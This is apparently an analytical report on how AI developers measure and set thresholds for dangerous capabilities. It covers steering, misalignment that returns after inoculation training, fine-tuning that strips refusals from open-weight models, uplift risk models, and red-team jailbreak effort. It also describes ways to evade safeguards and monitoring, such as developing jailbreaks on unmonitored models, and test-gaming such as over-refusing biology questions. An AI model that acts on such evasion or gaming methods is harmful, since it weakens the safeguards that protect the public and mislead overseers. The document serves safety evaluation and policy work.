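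Xu's other measure, of how much steering shifts the probabilities of the next word, is hard to interpret. The shift was at most 0.018 in one untrained Gemma-2 model, and Xu concludes that the direction had no effective connection to the output. The shift was even smaller, 0.004, in the largest trained Qwen-2.5 model, but Xu concludes that the behaviour there was already so well connected that steering could add little. If a low reading can mean either that a behaviour is out of reach or that it is readily available, a developer cannot set a limit on this measure.

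Steering strengths also have no common unit across models. Gemma-2 did best at a strength of 1 and broke down at 1.5, while Qwen-2.5 was still improving at 2. The most effective layer for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was layer 5 before instruction training and layer 18 after it. Dividing the size of the change by the typical size of the activations would make strengths easier to compare, but the same relative change can still have different effects in different layers.

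Comparing successive versions of one model seems more promising, as long as the direction keeps its meaning. Xu checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between the directions in the untrained and trained versions was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen-2.5 but only 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma-2.

The result also depends on how the testers choose the direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered an older model, Llama 2, on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. When they computed directions from the same examples but with differently worded prompts, the similarity between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A poor direction makes a behaviour seem to need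 a larger change than it does, so testers should try several directions and report the smallest change that brings the behaviour out.

Strong steering also damages the model and can make its answers incoherent. Such answers are no help to someone building a weapon, so testers should count only coherent ones. If the behaviour has not appeared by the strength at which the answers become incoherent, the result is censored, as it is when a search for a jailbreak fails.

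Steering can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. A behaviour that appears only in such a state is no threat to a hosted service, because its users can send text but cannot change the activations. In other cases, steering can understate what users could elicit with text. Gemma-2-9B scored 4.54 when Xu asked it for an analogy and 3.94 under steering, so a well-worded prompt may elicit a behaviour more strongly than steering does.

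None of these three steering studies, all by university researchers, ties a steering measure to a release decision. Xu does suggest using the shift in word probabilities to audit which abilities are accessible before a model's safety training. For now, steering seems better suited to finding behaviours to investigate further than to deciding whether to release a model.

### Behaviour that returns after training meant to contain it

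Internal states are easier to connect with risk when real prompts produce them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined models trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to include an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model tends to associate the behaviour with that instruction and show it less when the instruction is absent.

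With an empty system prompt, the treated versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. With the instruction used in training restored, the rate was 48.1%. Less direct prompts also raised the rate, and Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a prompt with the opposite meaning raised it. A developer that tested only with an empty system prompt would have judged the treatment a success.

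The researchers then tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back. They compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more often the behaviour returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one. Similarity of wording was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, about writing in capital letters, similarity of activations predicted the behaviour well, but wording had no predictive value.

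Unlike steering strength, this distance covers only states that a prompt can produce. A developer could use it to rank thousands of candidate prompts and run full tests on the closest. But the developer must already know which training produced the behaviour to have something to compare with. The results also come from one family of models, and they are correlations, so similar activations may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

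Mixing harmless data into training, or training on it afterwards, may not remove the behaviour either. Kwon and colleagues cite research by Dubiński and others in which certain cues could still bring out misbehaviour after each method. A developer that fixes a problem through further training should therefore test the model in contexts that resemble the original training, and treat a low rate of misbehaviour under default conditions as only part of the evidence.

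### Amounts of retraining

For an open-weight release, the amount of training needed to bring out a behaviour is a natural measure. OpenAI used a retraining test when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Additional training cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly 0% and could leave general ability intact. The researchers then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

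In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's own o3 on all but one of the company's tests, and about the same as o3 on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its policy, and Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. They did not retrain those other models, so the comparison probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added.

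This test fixes a large budget and measures the worst result, rather than looking for the smallest amount of training that would bring the behaviour out. That is sensible for published weights, because one well-funded group is enough to cause harm. It also means the safety case doesn't rely on refusal training. However, Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the maximum because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

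*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's resistance by how much retraining it withstands. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps.

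This resistance looks much smaller when converted into money. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of its peak speed would take roughly nine hours, which comes to about $20 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could afford tens of thousands of times as much. Computing may not be the main obstacle, though, because an attacker also has to find or write enough relevant text. A threshold for retraining should therefore specify the data as well as the computing. The number of steps is the least useful unit, because the amount of text processed in one step can vary enormously.

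Filtering probably has to be thorough to have this effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between that model and o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in this way. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document their filters flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total in the strictest version. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

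The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. A model that needs a great deal of retraining to recover dangerous knowledge can therefore still use that knowledge when the right document is in its context. A developer that sets a limit on retraining alone would miss this. For a hosted model, changes to the context matter most, along with retraining if customers can pay for it. For published weights, the developer must consider changes to context, activations and weights together, and judge the model by whichever combination is easiest for an attacker.

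## Risk models that turn a measurement into a threshold

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to defeat might be enough for a model that helps with credit-card fraud but far too weak for one that helps start a pandemic. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly says that two biological test results can be comparable as measures of task performance without supporting the same conclusions about safeguards or risk (NTI, 2026).

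A risk model combines the measured effort needed to elicit a behaviour with estimates of how many people would try to misuse the AI, how long they would persist, how much the AI would help those who succeeded in eliciting it, and how much harm they would then do. The result is an expected amount of harm, which the developer can compare with a limit.

### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could build such a risk model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer argues that its AI model, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars per year. The paper considers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.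 It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Uplift is how much further a model takes someone than the tools they already have. Clymer and colleagues estimate it in steps:

1. Experts estimate the existing risk, assuming that the developer does not release the model.
2. They estimate the risk if the developer released a version that answers every request. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities show how much it would raise a novice's chance of success.
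3. They use the red team's results to estimate how much the safeguards reduce that risk.
4. They subtract the existing risk from the risk with safeguards. The difference is the uplift.

In each situation, the risk is *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*. Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. Only *p* differs between the situations. (The printed formula for the existing risk contains the unprotected model's *p*, apparently by mistake.)

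Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices attempt ten attacks a year. Their average chance of success per attempt is 0.1% without the model, 1.1% with the unprotected model and 0.2% with the protected one. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then 0.01, 0.11 and 0.02 respectively, so the unprotected model would add 0.1 a year and the protected one would add 0.01.

### How red-team hours enter the model

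Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red team members then try to get the model to answer these requests, and the developer records how the number of fulfilled requests grows with the time each member spends. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives.

Evading safeguards delays the attacker. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day, so the work takes 20 days with the unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. A novice who would give up after 40 days would not reach it.

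By itself, the time to the first jailbreak is a poor input to a risk model. Suppose a misuser needs answers to 100 requests. On one model, a universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find may cover all of them with little further work. On a second model, each request needs its own half-hour jailbreak, so the first success comes much sooner but all 100 take 50 hours. A developer that timed only the first success would wrongly conclude that the second model was easier to misuse.

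Account bans need separate treatment, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The model rests on six assumptions. The paper acknowledges that some are false but argues that developers can choose cautious values for all of them. Two seem especially likely to make the estimate too low. The model takes the number of attempts per year as fixed, but an AI system that makes a weapon look achievable could lead more people to try. It also treats attempts as independent, although one person who posts a jailbreak can help others. The estimate could also be too high, because the testers are better than novices at evading safeguards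 and face no penalty for submitting wrong answers, whereas a real novice who followed wrong instructions could lose weeks.

The estimate for the unprotected model is uncertain too. Researchers can measure uplift with trials that compare participants who have the model's help with participants who do not. But the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that such trials are expensive and may not represent the most likely attackers or the facilities they could use.

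Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. A developer who uses one at least has to write down numbers that others can dispute. Companies had not done this when the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed their protections against biological misuse. It found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic that their safeguards were robust, but no complete safety case.

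### Monitoring after release

A risk estimate made before release can suddenly become outdated if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working for as long as the model is available. They can spend months on one approach, search social media for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys any whose black-market price falls below what a novice might spend.

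The developer reruns the uplift model with each new result. If it predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their projects.

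That margin disappears if an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days of getting a jailbreak. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. A developer would probably have to counter them with safeguards that still hold when one layer fails, or withhold the ability from the public.

### From a risk limit to a number of hours

A simpler risk model, again with invented numbers, shows which inputs matter most. It assumes that an unprotected AI model would add 0.1 incidents a year and that the developer will accept at most 0.01. The safeguards take *t* hours to defeat. The share of attackers who persist for longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time before an attacker gives up. Those who persist do as much harm as they would with the unprotected AI model, and the rest do none.

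The added risk with safeguards is then 0.1 × *e*^(−*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *t* = *T* ln 10, or about 2.3 times *T*. The safeguards must therefore hold for 46 hours if *T* is 20 hours, and for 230 hours if *T* is 100 hours. The table shows how the requirement changes with the unprotected risk.

| Added risk without safeguards (incidents a year) | Hours required if *T* = 20 | Hours required if *T* = 100 |
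|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 230 |
| 1 | 92 | 461 |

Multiplying the unprotected risk by ten adds 46 hours to the requirement when *T* is 20, and multiplying *T* by five multiplies the requirement by five. The required number of hours therefore depends heavily on how persistent attackers are, which a red team doesn't measure. If a developer assumed a *T* of 20 and required 46 hours, but *T* was really 100, it would face 0.063 incidents a year, over six times its limit.

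Clymer and colleagues would ask experts how long attackers persist. A developer could also look at how long its banned users kept trying, although probably few of them were serious attackers.

The value of *t* is also uncertain, because it should be the attacker's time, not the tester's. If *T* is 20 and a novice needs the same seven hours as an expert, the risk is 0.07, far above the limit. If the novice needs ten times as long, the risk is 0.003, well below the limit. Once someone publishes the method, *t* falls to a few minutes and the risk rises to almost 0.1.

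An average can also hide a small group of very determined people. Suppose that 90% of attackers give up after 10 hours on average and the other 10% after 500 hours. Safeguards that hold for 46 hours still stop nine attackers in ten, the same share as when everyone has a *T* of 20. But if the developer halves its limit, the safeguards must hold for 347 hours, compared with 60 when everyone has a *T* of 20. Nearly everyone still trying after 46 hours belongs to the determined group, and making the jailbreak slightly more difficult deters few of them.

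### Whether ten hours is a serious obstacle

In online discussions of Anthropic's safety policy, critics have objected that a jailbreak taking about ten hours is only a minor inconvenience for someone building a biological weapon. Such a project may take months or years. Ten hours is about 1% of six months' full-time work, and if *T* is 1,000 hours, a ten-hour delay stops only 1% of attackers.

For many harms, needing ten hours surely still deters people who would misuse a model only if it were easy. But this is a weak reply to the critics, who are worried about large-scale harm. In the uplift model, a novice who would give up after ten hours contributes no risk of such harm, because succeeding takes more than two weeks of work. Deterring casual users matters more for harms that take less effort, such as simple cyberattacks, and perhaps for people who start out curious and become more committed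 as they make progress.

The better reply is that searching for a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to catch the attacker. Most early attempts fail, and a burst of refused questions about pathogens is easy to notice. Suppose monitoring catches and stops 5% of the remaining attackers in each hour of searching. Even if nobody gives up, it will have stopped 40% of them after ten hours and 90% after 45.

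Detection also makes the requirement much less sensitive to *T*. In the worked example, raising *T* from 100 to 1,000 increases the time the safeguards need to hold from 230 hours to about 2,300 without detection, but only from 38 hours to 44 with the 5% chance of detection per hour. A developer that doesn't know how persistent attackers are can therefore gain more from better monitoring than from a better estimate of *T*.

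However, the 5% is also invented, and the benefit depends on what happens after detection. A banned user may open another account. A careful attacker could develop the jailbreak on another company's model, or on one with published weights, where nobody is watching, and then use only the finished method on the monitored model. Testers could measure detection by recording how often and when the monitoring flags them. Without that measurement, ten hours does look like a small obstacle to a committed attacker.

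### Choosing how much risk to accept

The limit of 0.01 incidents a year was invented too. Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in other industries choose their limits. Some regulators considered the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to have copied the limits of other industries or countries, and only a few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. The probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

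In the worked example, each tenfold reduction in the limit adds *T* ln 10 hours to the requirement. Moving from the loosest to the strictest of these limits would add 230 hours if *T* is 20, and 1,150 hours if *T* is 100. Even a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about acceptable risk therefore changes the requirement by an amount that may be achievable. But this assumes that attackers give up at a steady rate, which the determined minority in the earlier example would not do.

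A limit has to specify which harms it covers. The US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast separately, to 30 in a million each. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, a developer that accepts 0.01 incidents a year from each of biological, chemical and cyber misuse accepts three times as many incidents as one that applies the 0.01 limit to all three combined. The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

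For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk that AI adds. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death is much worse than a 5% rise in a rare one. For new dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, there is no existing risk to subtract.

The risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison includes competitors' models, a developer can argue that its own adds almost nothing, and every competitor can argue the same. Ten companies that each add 0.01 incidents a year together add 0.1, as much as the safeguards in the worked example were supposed to prevent. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the combined risk from all available models, but it would then have to divide that limit among companies.

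Benefits can justify a higher limit. Koessler and colleagues would count them when setting the limit, not when deciding whether a particular model meets it. Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit to society justifies one expected death, measuring the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it can leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

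A second limit lets a developer take the cost of reducing risk into account. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the developer in the worked example used limits of 0.01 and 0.001 with a *T* of 20, it would withhold a model whose safeguards held for less than 46 hours and release one whose safeguards held for more than 92. It could release a model at 60 hours only if further improvements were unreasonably expensive.

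Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set these limits, because the public would suffer the harm and companies have weaker incentives to prevent it. They want companies to set their own limits until regulators do.

### Why the estimate should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare and hard to foresee. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how.

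A strict rule would also give companies an incentive to underestimate *T*. In the worked example, a model whose safeguards hold for 50 hours passes if *T* is 20 and fails if it is 100. A company that wanted to release the model would only have to argue for the lower figure, which would be hard to disprove. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can see how to produce the desired total.

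An estimate can still affect a release without deciding it. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company could have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. This seems the right approach while the most important inputs are guesses. But the company should fix these requirements in advance, because otherwise it can acknowledge that the estimate is over the limit and release the model anyway.

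### Safeguard levels for different attackers

A developer that can't estimate *T* can instead decide which attackers its safeguards must stop. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) proposes combining test results into "safeguard levels" that show whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. The levels would cover how easily someone can bypass the model's own protections, as well as access controls and monitoring after release, which current evaluations often leave out.

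GovAI wants developers to report on each major version of the service separately, since the same model may have weaker protections for some customers than for others. Developers would also specify how the protections must strengthen as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier. They would publish how often the service refuses harmless requests, to show how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Vetted researchers could have fewer restrictions if other oversight made up for the difference.

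A level tied to a type of attacker is easier to check than a number of incidents per year, because a developer can hire testers with similar skills and resources. But someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable for release when safeguards stop a lone novice but not a trained group. That depends on how many trained groups there are and what they could already do without the model. GovAI describes the levels as a preliminary sketch.

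### Noticing that a model has crossed a threshold

A well-chosen threshold gives no protection if tests fail to show that a model has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse this problem mathematically. They place AI models on a single scale of danger and assume that evaluators estimate danger as the highest level their tests detect. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the probability that they have not yet revealed the crossing when models are *x* steps past the threshold is *e*^(−*kx*).

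In one illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, models become more dangerous by one step per period, and the threshold is at 5. Sensitive tests reveal that the threshold has been crossed after half a period on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 periods on average, and there is a just under 10% chance that they never reveal it.

The results get worse if evaluators have few tests for levels above 6. The less sensitive tests then miss the crossing 40% of the time. When they reveal it, the average delay is 1.27 periods. This is shorter than before only because the tests now miss many crossings they would have revealed late. A developer that reports only how quickly it noticed past problems could therefore look better as its testing gets worse. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

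Bova and colleagues expect competition to make this more likely, because companies have less time to build difficult tests before the next release. If evaluators also test only a few models, with large jumps in ability between them, they may get no warning until a model is well past the threshold. The paper recommends splitting the testing budget between dangers near the current level and more severe ones. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and the researchers found it hard to estimate how sensitive real tests are.

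The same reasoning applies to safeguards that fail after release. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk exceeded the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. If the developer needs one month to respond, it has two months to notice the jailbreak. If it tests monthly and each test has a 50% chance of finding the jailbreak, there is a 25% chance that both tests miss it. If it tests every three months, it might not run a test in those two months.

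## The thresholds written into company policies and rules

Most of the limits developers have set for themselves are in safety frameworks, published documents that describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of these frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to define tiers of risk.

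The table compares five frameworks and the safety chapter of the EU code. Anthropic's entry is based on version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and xAI's on the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe the versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

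| Framework | What it limits | Number given for biological risk? | What follows when a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No | Protections described in words, and published risk reports |
| OpenAI | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | No | At "High", no release without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
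| Google DeepMind | Abilities that could lead to severe harm through misuse, AI research or misalignment | No | Security and deployment measures, with a halt if they are insufficient |
| Meta | How far a model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | No | At "critical", a halt to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | Estimated risk from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Not since June 2026 | No release unless xAI judges the risk acceptable |
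| EU code | Tiers based on capabilities, with other measures optional | Each company sets its own tiers, which must be measurable | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |

Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do. For biological weapons, they usually specify who the model could help and the baseline against which that help is measured. OpenAI's "High" level means meaningful help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests using the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps competitors' models out of the comparison. Anthropic can still consider competitors' models when it decides whether to proceed, but if they play a major role in its argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

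Thresholds rarely depend on how easily someone can elicit a dangerous capability. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception. Its lowest level for weapons includes models that do not respond to questions about attacks with them, so a capable model that reliably refuses could get the same rating as one that knows nothing. That rating would be too low if a jailbreak could get the capable model to reveal what it knows.

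The EU code leaves more room for measures of accessibility. Companies must define their tiers in terms of capabilities but may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". A company could therefore add the number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak.

### How strong the safeguards must be

OpenAI commits to "robust and effective" safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer present a strong case that the model's protections are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For novel weapons, the protections should also hold against well-resourced groups.

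It is hard to say whether a given test result meets these standards, because their wording can support opposite conclusions. If the UK AI Security Institute needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, the developer could argue that the jailbreak is not sustainable because the developer will fix the weakness within days. A critic could reply that seven hours of work poses no difficulty for a well-resourced group.

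Anthropic comes closest to a measurable standard where it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could attack the old and new classifiers with the same methods and compare how long each holds out. But the new classifiers only have to match the old ones, so protection could still fall as attacks improve. Suppose the originals withstood experts for 40 hours when they were new but would withstand today's attack tools for only 5. A replacement that lasts 6 hours would meet the standard, although attackers would need less than a sixth of the time they once did.

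### xAI's two numerical limits

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* with two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with the nonprofit SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both limits in its revision of 30 December. The June 2026 framework gives no numerical limits, though xAI may still use them internally. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" with safety margins and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

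An answer rate of 1 in 20 offers little protection against someone who keeps trying, since 14 independent attempts would give about an even chance of an answer. The same rate could also mean that the model always answers one restricted query in 20 and never answers the others. Repeating a query would then be useless, but anyone who asked one of the answered queries would succeed immediately, and everyone else could try rewording theirs.

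The limit also didn't specify whether the queries included attacks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether the model refused requests for help with serious crimes with no attack, with a jailbreak in the user's message, and with a jailbreak in the system message. A model could be below the 5% limit with no attack and far above it with either jailbreak.

Even when a test includes attacks, its result depends on which ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, including under attack, but the attacks on the underlying model were templates that fit into a single message. FAR.AI's ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology each worked on at least 75% of requests, which is at least 15 times xAI's old limit. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests covered different models and different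 requests, but a low answer rate is weak evidence of how a model would respond to attacks the developer hasn't tried.

The limit was at least easy to check. 59 refusals in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% on queries like those in the test, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

The MASK limit was weaker still, because a model that lied in 49% of the cases would have passed. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This seems right for the more extreme scenarios, because whether a model misstates facts under pressure might not predict whether it would sabotage its developer.

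xAI also argued its way around the number. It wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. As the forum version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, the limit contained no exception for coding models. The same post noted that xAI didn't report whether it had met the limit on restricted queries.

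### Training to the test

A developer could meet a limit on answer rates without making its model much safer. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model answers 30% of restricted queries. The developer trains the model to refuse the 200 queries in the test and close variations of them. The model now passes the test by answering only 2% of its queries, but it still answers 25% of new ones, which is five times the limit.

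This can happen without intent to cheat. A developer that adjusts its filters until the score falls below 5% will tend to end up with filters that suit those particular queries. The risk was probably higher for xAI's biology test because xAI trained the models, helped to write the questions and reported the results. Questions from a public benchmark such as MASK can also get into the training data by accident.

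A developer can also improve a score with a system prompt. xAI, for example, uses one to tell its models not to deceive users. If the test includes this instruction, the result may be accurate for xAI's own chatbot but too optimistic for a business customer that writes its own instructions. A developer can also lower the rate at which its model answers restricted queries by having it refuse nearly every question about biology. xAI's test included harmless queries, which could have revealed such excessive refusals, but the limit applied only to restricted queries.

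An outside evaluator could make such a limit harder to game by writing new queries for each release and keeping them secret. The gap between the developer's result and the evaluator's, 23 percentage points in the example, would then show how far the developer had fitted the model to its own test. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to look for weaknesses in its refusals, but the company's numerical limit had applied to its own test.

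Capability thresholds can tempt developers to test too weakly. In its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models' capabilities was low. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could leave out the same methods on purpose, and outsiders would struggle to notice unless it published its procedure.

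### When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger set of protections, ASL-3, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the ordinary protections, ASL-2, only for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt was a reason to use the stronger ones. If the policy had required ASL-3 only after a model was proven to have crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have released the same model with ASL-2.

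The problem also arose with other abilities, and by February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later that month, when explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described models as being for a time in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests don't clearly show whether they are safe or dangerous.

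Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists otherwise needed for work on novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protections for both levels.

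The additional protections are reassuring, but the CB-2 threshold did not trigger them, so outsiders can't tell from the threshold what Anthropic will do with its next model.

It is also easier to conclude that a model hasn't crossed such a threshold than that it has. Testing whether a model can take someone all the way to a working novel weapon would be unethical, so evaluators only test parts of the process. They need evidence about nearly every part to show that a model has reached CB-2, but only one missing or uncertain part to argue that it hasn't. An honest evaluator could therefore keep concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold while the model improves at each step.

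### Intermediate warning levels

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. Each level would cover one bottleneck in developing a weapon and depend on something a company can measure, such as how quickly participants in a trial finish a task or how often experts have to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to which result triggers each protection. For example, it might extend its classifiers to a certain planning step if people using the model finished that step in half the time a comparison group took.

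Partial evidence would then be enough to trigger a protection, and the company would have to justify omitting that protection. Committing in advance would also make it harder for the company to reinterpret the results close to a release date. People would still have to judge which bottlenecks matter and how large an improvement counts.

If a model removes one bottleneck while a harder one remains, restrictions would hinder legitimate biologists with little reduction in risk. Early levels should therefore trigger lighter measures, such as closer monitoring or more testing, with the most restrictive ones reserved for later levels.

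Anthropic similarly turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching it prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might make sense for automated research.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

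A fixed number lets outsiders compare companies and notice breaches. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was harmless, and Anthropic said it had allowed better testing, but nobody could have identified a three-day breach if the promise had been to test "regularly". Staff can also cite a fixed number when they object to a release that is worth a great deal of money. Management can overrule them, but only by breaking or changing a published rule.

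xAI's experience shows how little this protects when the company controls the rule. It excused one model's result, then removed both numbers ten months after publishing them. There may have been good reasons to abandon such poor limits. But the replacement gives outsiders no published figure to check.

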